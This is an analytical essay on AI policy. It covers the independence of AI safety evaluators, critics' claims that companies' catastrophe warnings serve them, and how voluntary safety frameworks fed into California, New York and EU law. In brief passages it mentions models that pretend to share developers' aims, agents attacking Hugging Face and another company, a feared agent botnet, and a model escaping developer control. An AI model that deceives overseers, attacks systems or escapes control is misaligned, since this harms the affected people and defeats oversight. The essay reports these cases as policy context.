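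Public institutes have an advantage that no nonprofit can gain by negotiating better terms. METR can complain if a company shuts it out, but a government institute can report the refusal to lawmakers, who can require access. The institutes' access has been voluntary because legislatures have not required it.

### What evaluators can say in reply

Evaluators have published unfavorable findings about AI companies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might well have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted parts of the review, and METR had the right to say so. NPR reports that METR's companion assessment led to calls for new regulation. Evaluators have also reported weaknesses in how AI companies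 oversee their own systems.

These reports are good evidence that the companies don't dictate conclusions, but they don't rule out a milder bias, like the one the Cochrane review found in company-sponsored drug trials. Checking for that bias in AI evaluations would require comparing a fair number of assessments of the same systems by groups with and without ties to the companies. Nobody can do this yet, because groups without ties have rarely had the access they need to make such assessments.

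A second defence is that nobody else could do the work, so a rule excluding everyone who had ever worked for an AI company would leave amateurs to evaluate the companies. Anthropic lists expertise as a requirement alongside independence, and gives the example of recognising when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. The need for expertise is a strong argument against banning former employees, but it doesn't count against a four-year disclosure rule, which would exclude nobody. Cardiology also has a limited supply of experts, and its guideline panels let members with industry ties join the discussion but not vote.

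Transluce's revenue figures best illustrate the third reply, that readers can judge for themselves as long as evaluators are candid. Few people would have discovered the 32% figure on their own. Disclosing funding is most useful when readers can also see the evidence, because they can then look for places where donors' interests might have affected the reasoning. If a report is heavily redacted, readers can only trust all of it somewhat less, and they can't tell how much less.

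METR tried a partial remedy in its report on four companies in early 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, then published a report covering all four that also drew on its tests of public models. The companies still controlled which non-public information METR could disclose, but readers could compare some of the findings with models that anyone can use.

### The charge that evaluators want control

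Some critics think the evaluators are too independent. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) portrays them as a partisan class of supposedly neutral experts who want to oversee the technology. The foundation campaigns against online censorship and sees AI evaluation as the successor to the "trust and safety" work of social media companies. It objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government. In its account, evaluators publicise alarming incidents, charities subsidise journalists who report on those incidents, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power.

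The foundation and Bak-Coleman both point out that investors in AI companies also fund the groups that assess those companies. Bak-Coleman worries that the industry will influence the evaluators, while the foundation worries that the evaluators and their allies will govern the companies, and through them what people can read and ask.

Under the November agreements, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides what they see and can ask for deletions. Nothing in the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release, so the agreements don't look like a seizure of power. The chief executive's opinions on immigration have no obvious bearing on how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

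But people who choose a career in AI safety mostly believe that AI is dangerous, and they may be quicker to see danger in ambiguous evidence. Rules about shares and salaries would not reveal this bias. The letter's second condition, on admitting evaluators with differing viewpoints and publishing their disagreements, is a better safeguard, provided companies include some evaluators who doubt that AI is dangerous.

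The foundation's complaint would also be stronger if governments made embedded evaluation compulsory. Companies would have to admit evaluators whose objections could delay a product, and those evaluators would hold public power without being elected or answering to anyone who was. Bank supervisors at least work for an agency that legislators can question and reform. The signatories of the September letter want their conditions codified and enforced, but the letter leaves open who would appoint the evaluators and who could remove them.

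## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them

The heads of AI companies say that AI is dangerous, as do the people who evaluate those companies. Few industries have behaved this way. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies cast doubt on evidence of harm to delay regulation, which *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls a "Deny and Delay Playbook". An AI company that predicts catastrophe seems to be doing the opposite, but many critics think it still profits from its warnings.

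Critics describe three ways that warnings of catastrophe may serve the companies that issue them. Warnings may advertise the product, because a system that could take over the internet also sounds capable of business tasks such as sales. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long called this "doom marketing". Warnings may also distract people from harms that AI already causes, or lead to rules that favour large companies.

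### What each charge requires

Warnings work as advertising if customers or investors treat them as evidence of what the product can do, and if this brings in more money than the company loses to frightened customers, lawsuits and new rules. Investors are more likely than customers to treat warnings this way, because customers can try a model for themselves, while investors are paying partly for models that don't exist yet and have to rely on forecasts of what those models will be able to do. A warning that AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous is one such forecast.

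Warnings of extinction distract from other harms only if attention is scarce, so that time a politician spends on extinction is time not spent on discrimination, surveillance or the electricity that data centres use. For the distraction to serve a company, the company must also have more reason to fear discussion of those subjects than discussion of catastrophe. The distraction argument fails if hearing about extinction makes people more worried about AI in general.

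Warnings can bring a company favourable rules only if legislators act on them and the resulting law suits the company better than what would have happened otherwise. A strict law could help the company by keeping out small competitors, for instance by requiring a licence that costs millions, while a weak law could help it by taking the place of a stronger one. People who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture usually have strict laws in mind, but a company may gain just as much from a weak one.

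The charges of distraction and capture are hard to reconcile, because a company that wants favourable rules needs politicians to act, while one that wants a distraction is better off if they only talk. A company could get both from a law that dealt only with catastrophe.

Each charge can also be about either motives or effects. Someone who says that Dario Amodei predicts catastrophe in order to sell shares is accusing him of bad faith. But the charge of legitimation requires only that his predictions help to sell shares, which they could do even if he is sincere.

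### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). He said that both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety, and he wanted a pause in development.

Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators came a few days later, as part of a larger proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the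 whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Embedded evaluators were the first of Amodei's three steps, and the only one Anthropic could take alone. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. The third was for democratic governments to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. None of these steps required anyone to stop training models. Amodei thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense then, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

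He also wrote that companies could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Critics were suspicious partly because a slowdown that applies equally to everyone leaves the leading company in the lead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that an unregulated race would end badly, but he objected to letting the industry police itself.

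Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay. On 23 September Altman attended a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI. By then, he and Amodei were both saying that governments should regulate the most advanced models and that independent testers should examine them before release.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press argued that the companies stood to gain from their warnings through political influence before the American midterm elections and money from the coming share offerings. Both companies needed new capital, and Coxon's resignation gave them an occasion to present themselves as cautious market leaders. The experts, analysts and former government evaluators Burke interviewed thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied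 that it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, mentioned its recent pause in training and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

These are informed opinions about motives and likely benefits, and nobody in the analysis measured a benefit. Events in Washington support part of the analysis. President Trump had called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, so the companies were unlikely to face a strict federal law that month. Two days after the analysis appeared, six companies signed his voluntary accord. The month of warnings had therefore produced promises that the companies would carry out themselves, whether or not they had wanted this.

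### Alexander's three arguments

Alexander replied to such suspicions in October. He thinks this debate, unlike many others about AI, isn't hard to resolve, because all three charges are "clearly false".

He argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. By his account, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% said that safety research should be a higher priority. He also cites the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for deep learning. LeCun says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

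The survey is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence that the fear is independent of them, because Abdalla and Abdalla found that academics without a company post often have other ties to companies. Warnings from people who left and gave up money are more persuasive. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected that refusing could cost him about $2 million in shares. His refusal is hard to explain if he only wanted to raise the value of those shares.

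Alexander's second argument is that company leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. In October 2013 Amodei, who was not working in technology at the time, discussed the risks of superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. By 2017 he was at OpenAI and worrying publicly about an arms race in which companies neglected safety. Page Hedley, whom he had hired as an adviser, proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept responding with "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

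This is strong evidence that Amodei is sincere, since he can hardly have debated Yudkowsky to promote a share offering thirteen years later. But the exchange with Brockman also shows that executives of one company can have very different aims, and a warning that one of them issues out of fear can be useful to another who is trying to raise money. A long-held belief also doesn't explain why someone voices it more loudly at a particular moment. Amodei gave reasons for his timing, and the attack on Hugging Face was new, but investors were also about to decide what his company was worth.

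These two arguments answer the charge of bad faith well, but they are much weaker against the claim that the warnings serve the companies regardless of motive. A policy expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, observed that industry can support people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs", without having to change anyone's mind.

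The remaining argument concerns the effects of the warnings. Alexander writes that if these plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb", presumably because companies would lose more from such warnings than they could gain. Some events in 2026 fit this. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* treats alarm about safety as a burden on Anthropic's share offering. In the same dispute, the British politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty to govern the development of superintelligence, which a company is unlikely to want from its marketing.

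On the other hand, Anthropic had been issuing warnings for years when Bloomberg put its value at $965 billion in June. It had just filed confidentially to go public, and days later it suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from a slowdown. The warnings hadn't ruined the company, though nobody knows what it would have been worth without them. Someone may also have adopted a plan that was foolish, so this argument is weaker than the other two as a defence of anybody's honesty.

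### Attention to other harms

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued in the Associated Press analysis that warnings of catastrophe distract from current problems. She said companies are more comfortable discussing unproven future threats than mass surveillance, hacking incidents, the use of AI in war or the environmental effects of data centres. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she said, while militaries already use these systems to kill people.

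Hacking doesn't fit her argument, because Amodei drew attention to an embarrassing incident that had already happened, the Hugging Face attack, by making it one of his two reasons for slowing down. Military use is also a poor example for Anthropic, which quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. Her argument is more convincing about data centres and other subjects that a company has little to gain from raising.

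Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, saying that since its first safety policy the company has concentrated on possible catastrophes and neglected harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People have used its chatbot for fraud and, according to security researchers, to steal data from the Mexican government. A company can respond that defences against today's hackers also help against future ones, but this kind of overlap does not exist for every harm. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that deskilling and addiction are overlooked risks of AI, at a time when company-led initiatives help determine which risks get priority. Both risks come from heavy use of a product, which is what the seller wants.

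Critics have therefore identified subjects that companies might like to avoid. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw people's attention away from such subjects. They showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic risk, while others dealt with its immediate effects on society or with its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but they remained just as worried about immediate harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did throughout.

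This is evidence against the claim that the warnings distract the public. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and newspapers, which have limited time and space even if people can worry about two things at once. To test Nicolas Kayser-Bril's complaint about the EU AI Act negotiations, someone would have to compare the legislative agenda before and after the warnings, and separate their effect from that of other events in those months.

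### What companies have asked legislators for

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and other policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. At the time, the United States had no law on general-purpose AI and the European Union was about to adopt one. They counted a policy as captured only if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence, which excluded failed lobbying and lobbying for laws that served the public interest.

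The experts described many ways in which companies influenced policy:

| Form of influence | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and promoting congenial research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding some facts and publicising others | 9 |
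| Status | Using the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American policy. When asked what they feared, most named rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three mentioned attempts to use regulation against competitors, and two of those were sceptical. One said AI companies weren't seeking barriers to competition because their products weren't yet profitable, a reason that is no longer convincing. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars, an argument that has, if anything, become stronger.

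Interviewees also described distractions unrelated to catastrophe. One expert thought that the attention paid to text and image generators let policing, surveillance and military uses of AI go unexamined. Another said that companies liked to argue over technical details, which they knew more about than anyone else. Some executives, unlike Amodei, told politicians that people who really understood the technology weren't afraid of it.

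Later research suggests that industry mostly argues against regulation directly. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires AI development. The count reflects what journalists chose to cover, and Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture occurs. But if industry mainly used fear of extinction to get the rules it wants, that fear ought to have been more prominent in such a collection.

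They also mention a super PAC, an American political fund that may spend without limit, whose founders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Brockman. It has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". So in 2026 OpenAI's chief executive was asking for regulation while its president was backing a fund with different priorities.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined a more formal channel of influence, the public comments that American agencies invite on proposed rules. Critics have worried that companies could use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and inquiries about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than others in comments of the same length, and universities,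 governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This casts doubt on the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. But the study doesn't cover private meetings, where Wei's experts thought companies exert much of their influence, and officials may give weight to a company's opinion even when it cites no sources.

This material offers little support for the idea that large companies want strict rules as a barrier to competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator and so might be expected to make this claim. But it concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades, and says they have more often used existing regulation to their advantage.

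Anthropic's draft law is the best evidence of what a company asks for after it warns of catastrophe. In October 2026 *Politico* obtained a confidential draft that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. The law would also override some state AI laws.

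People who share Anthropic's fears were among the angriest critics of its draft AI bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already under discussion in Congress. He argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that passing it could prevent a stronger law. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that it had promised changes within days.

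Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said policymakers had asked to see the company's published proposals as a bill. He said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, granted that nobody's opening draft contains everything they want, but objected that a company that offers weak terms as a starting point has shown it could accept them.

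Later events give Cimino's explanation some support. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. That goes well beyond the power to block a model in an emergency. But he wrote it after the backlash, so the proposal may be a result of the criticism as much as something Anthropic had always intended. Anthropic has also disagreed with its competitors at least once, over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

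The October draft fits the fear of weak rules that Wei's experts expressed, and it doesn't look like a barrier against small competitors. It also allows a more precise version of the distraction charge than Shoker's. Under the draft, the government could block a model only for three kinds of catastrophe, so it could not block a product for discriminating against millions of people. Other laws might still apply to that product, depending on which state laws the bill displaced. A company's account of the danger can thus affect which harms the law covers, even if the public still worries about all of them.

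### Investors, recruits and the MisAnthropic Statement

There is much less evidence on whether warnings affect investment and trust. Amodei supplies some, though he writes about safety practices rather than warnings. In his November essay, he says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to recruit joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice, and that he "sometimes" sees a similar effect with customers. Amodei presents this as competition improving the whole industry, and it may be, but it is also a chief executive's testimony that a reputation for caution attracts skilled staff.

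A warning can also bring a company closer to its customers more directly. When Anthropic warned about the hacking ability of its model Mythos, it formed a coalition of large companies to deal with the problem. A Tech Policy Press article criticised the coalition for including no unions or civil society groups, but acknowledged that some competitors would simply have released the model. The coalition was a sensible way to repair vulnerable software, but it also put Anthropic at the centre of a group of powerful businesses that had reason to want its help.

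On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics issued *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence text intended to undo any advantage the company's reputation gave it with investors. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good.

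The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote the paper on safetywashing. The center had also published the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei and Altman signed. An institute that had once publicly associated itself with Anthropic was now telling investors not to trust the company.

Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatories by the evening of the first day of trading. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the mathematician Peter Scholze, and Thomas Metzinger. Tyler Johnston, who has argued that industry insiders spread the story that safety is a corporate scheme, also signed. So did Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement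 that wants AI built as fast as possible.

Soares and Verdon could sign the same text because it says that Anthropic warns of a danger and then races towards it, without saying whether the danger is real. Someone who believes the warning will find this reckless, and someone who doesn't will find it dishonest. The breadth of the coalition therefore shows how widely people distrust Anthropic's reputation, but not that they agree on what is wrong with the company. Some signatories also had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models that strict safety rules could restrict.

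*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's announcement, contrasted the company's safety branding with its conduct. According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the organisers accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The charge that warnings serve as advertising is most plausible here, because the danger and the selling point are the same forecast. But this doesn't prove that the warning is a sales technique, since a company going public has to tell investors about serious risks. If Amodei believes that AI will soon improve itself, he would mislead investors by leaving out either the danger or the advantage.

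Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly, but Amodei's November essay addresses the general accusation. He admits to a tension, since a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

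Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists can compare how their price changes after each warning with how the share prices of similar companies change. If Anthropic's shares regularly rose more, that would support the charge that the warnings are advertising, although investors might be responding to a new model announced in the same week.

Hendrycks also claimed that some groups supported the statement privately but were afraid to sign it. Outsiders can't check this without knowing which groups he meant, and an organiser has an obvious reason to suggest that more groups support his statement than signed it. Still, the fear would be understandable in an institute that depends on Anthropic for model access or on Anthropic's employees for donations. If Hendrycks is right, the public has been hearing less criticism of Anthropic from the people who know it best.

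## Whether voluntary safety work delays binding law or prepares it

Legislators pass a safety law only if they think it necessary and know what to put in it, and voluntary safety work can affect both. If AI companies already test their models and let outsiders evaluate them, voters and officials may conclude that a law would add little. Wagner made this complaint about ethics in 2018, and it is central to premise 4, that the legitimacy companies gain weakens pressure for binding rules. But the same work produces tests, trained staff and written policies, which legislators can make compulsory.

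Which effect matters more may depend on how likely a law already was. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a formal model by the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, self-regulation saves the cost of administering a law but causes delay. Activists gain from it when no regulator is likely to act, since companies then restrain themselves only to prevent or end boycotts. But if a regulator is ready to act, companies restrain themselves to forestall regulation, which leaves activists worse off. On this reasoning, the same pledge could help activists in Washington, where the president opposes strict rules on AI, and hurt them in California, where the legislature has been willing to pass such rules.

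### Experiments on plastic, eggs and greenwashing

The best evidence that voluntary measures reduce demand for law comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, asking about rules on six environmental issues, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. All three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter regulation when they learned of fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

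Malhotra thinks this happens outside environmental policy too. In a 2019 article for Stanford GSB, he suggested that stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply, may keep governments from imposing a tax. The results also fit Ochigame's view that companies fear restrictive laws more than moderate ones, since the programmes reduced support for the harshest rules.

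The effect may be weaker for AI than for packaging because voluntary AI measures seldom cover the whole industry. Some of the best open models come from Chinese companies that sign none of the American pledges. An experiment also measures opinion shortly after people read about a programme, whereas a bill takes months or years to pass. If a company's agents attack another company in the meantime, as OpenAI's did, any reassurance may not last.

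In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found the opposite effect in two studies of whether people want legislation after companies change their own practices, as when a food company switches to cage-free eggs. They expected that people might either think the problem was solved or notice it for the first time. Announcements of such changes could increase support for a law, though the effect depended on people's politics. An AI company that lets outside evaluators test its models might similarly be telling the public that the models need watching.

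How effective people think voluntary measures are also depends on what critics say about them. In an experiment with 2,112 Swiss voters, Kolcava found that accusing companies of greenwashing made people see self-regulation as less effective, although the effect on their demand for law was less straightforward. If the same is true of AI, critics who accuse companies of ethics washing may undo some of the harm they describe.

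*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) calls this line of research "small but growing". This research shows that voluntary measures can reduce support for law, but not that they usually do.

### What people want for AI

Nobody seems to have repeated Malhotra's experiment for AI by telling some participants about safety teams or outside evaluators and then comparing how much regulation they want. The closest recent experiment is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), which showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. People who read positive messages became more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. However, the messages described the technology's effects, not companies' efforts to restrain themselves.

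*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the effect of trust in AI companies on support for stronger regulation was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was. This result does not clearly count against premise 4. If safety work reassures people, it presumably does so by making AI seem less risky, so holding perceived risk constant removes the effect the critics have in mind.

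Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. They too found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation, in an analysis that also included perceived risk. In the main experiment, participants chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first rather than innovation, but only about three points more likely if it put governments in charge rather than companies.

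People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government control. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. When participants rated the options separately, even the less popular ones scored above the midpoint. Many people thus want AI made safe and care much less about who does it, so a credible voluntary programme could satisfy them.

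American voters favor government oversight of AI more firmly when a pollster asks them to choose directly between it and self-regulation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 43% of adults thought the rules AI companies had proposed were mainly for the companies' benefit, while 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. A third said they didn't know enough to judge.

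These polls suggest that years of pledges had not persuaded most Americans to leave safety to the companies. They can't show how much more support binding rules would have had without the pledges.

One result in the institute's poll illustrates how a moderate option can draw support away from a ban. When the alternative was allowing local data centres with no AI rules, 57% of respondents chose to ban them, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety requirements and other protections. Those protections were compulsory, so this is not evidence about voluntary measures. But it suggests that critics who want a technology stopped have reason to worry about any safeguard that makes it more acceptable, including one the law requires.

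### The safety framework before it was law

The published safety framework is the easiest voluntary practice to trace from company policy into law, because its whole history is recent and public. In it, a company states which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, drawing on ideas from the group that became METR. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

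Governments first encouraged companies to publish safety frameworks without requiring it. The commitments the Biden administration negotiated from July 2023 did not include publishing a framework. The companies said these commitments would last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the pledges were temporary, at least on paper. In October 2023 Biden also ordered developers to report safety test results to the government for any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but state legislators reused its computing threshold.

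At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies went further by promising to publish frameworks that defined intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. No American statute has since required as much. Companies have a mixed record of keeping such pledges, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* warns that the pledges can give "the illusion" that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

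### SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, five months after Anthropic published its first safety framework. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose violations caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

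OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks. Anthropic asked for changes, including dropping a proposed state agency and reducing powers to act before harm occurred. After the legislature made many of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

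Institutes and academics were divided over the bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the founder of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, supported it, and so did more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directed Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argued that the bill would harm academic research and open models.

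The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. If premise 4 explains the veto, voluntary safety measures should appear among the arguments against the bill, but they hardly do. Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also mentioned that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing guidance on national security risks. That guidance would have been voluntary, so this is a small sign of the effect critics describe.

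Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who opposed the bill, made nearly the opposite argument from the critics. She objected that the bill relied on guidance that industry and the federal standards agency had not yet produced. She saw the immaturity of voluntary safety work as a reason to wait, so more such work would have weakened her objection.

Wiener argued repeatedly that his bill required the largest developers only to do what they had already promised. This was awkward for companies that had signed the Seoul commitments a few months earlier, and it shows how a pledge can help a legislator even if the company made it to avoid legislation.

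The AI industry matters a great deal to California's economy, and lobbying or fear of losing companies may have influenced Newsom more than the reasons in his veto message. Neither of those pressures depends on safety teams. SB 1047 is therefore a poor example of voluntary safety work preventing a law, although it was the strictest American AI bill of its time to reach a governor's desk.

### What became binding

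**California's SB 53** followed a year later. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, including Li, whose report recommended more transparency from developers. Wiener wrote a new bill along those lines, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Since January 2026, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models past the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They may not punish staff who report such dangers. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

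SB 53 requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have. The new law doesn't require a shutdown capability or outside audits, though one draft would have required audits from 2030. It also doesn't set a level of safety that a developer's framework must achieve. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. So the law didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping the pause commitment in its scaling policy in February 2026.

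Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said the bill would formalise what leading companies already did. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreements were voluntary, so OpenAI was proposing its cooperation with government testers as a substitute for obeying a state law, which is fairly direct evidence for premise 4. The request largely failed, since SB 53 contains no such general exemption.

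New York's RAISE Act lost more of its original provisions before becoming law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. She signed it in December on the condition that the legislature would bring it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

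The European Union made safety frameworks part of a wider law. France, Germany and Italy had tried to prevent this in November 2023 by proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for general-purpose models, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral. Critics fear that self-regulation will replace binding law in this way, but the proposal failed. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the code of practice of July 2025 explains how a company can do so, starting with a safety framework.

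Companies can choose whether to sign the European code, but they must meet the duties in the act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and still has to comply with the act in some other way. A large group of European businesses had asked for a two-year delay to important parts of the act.

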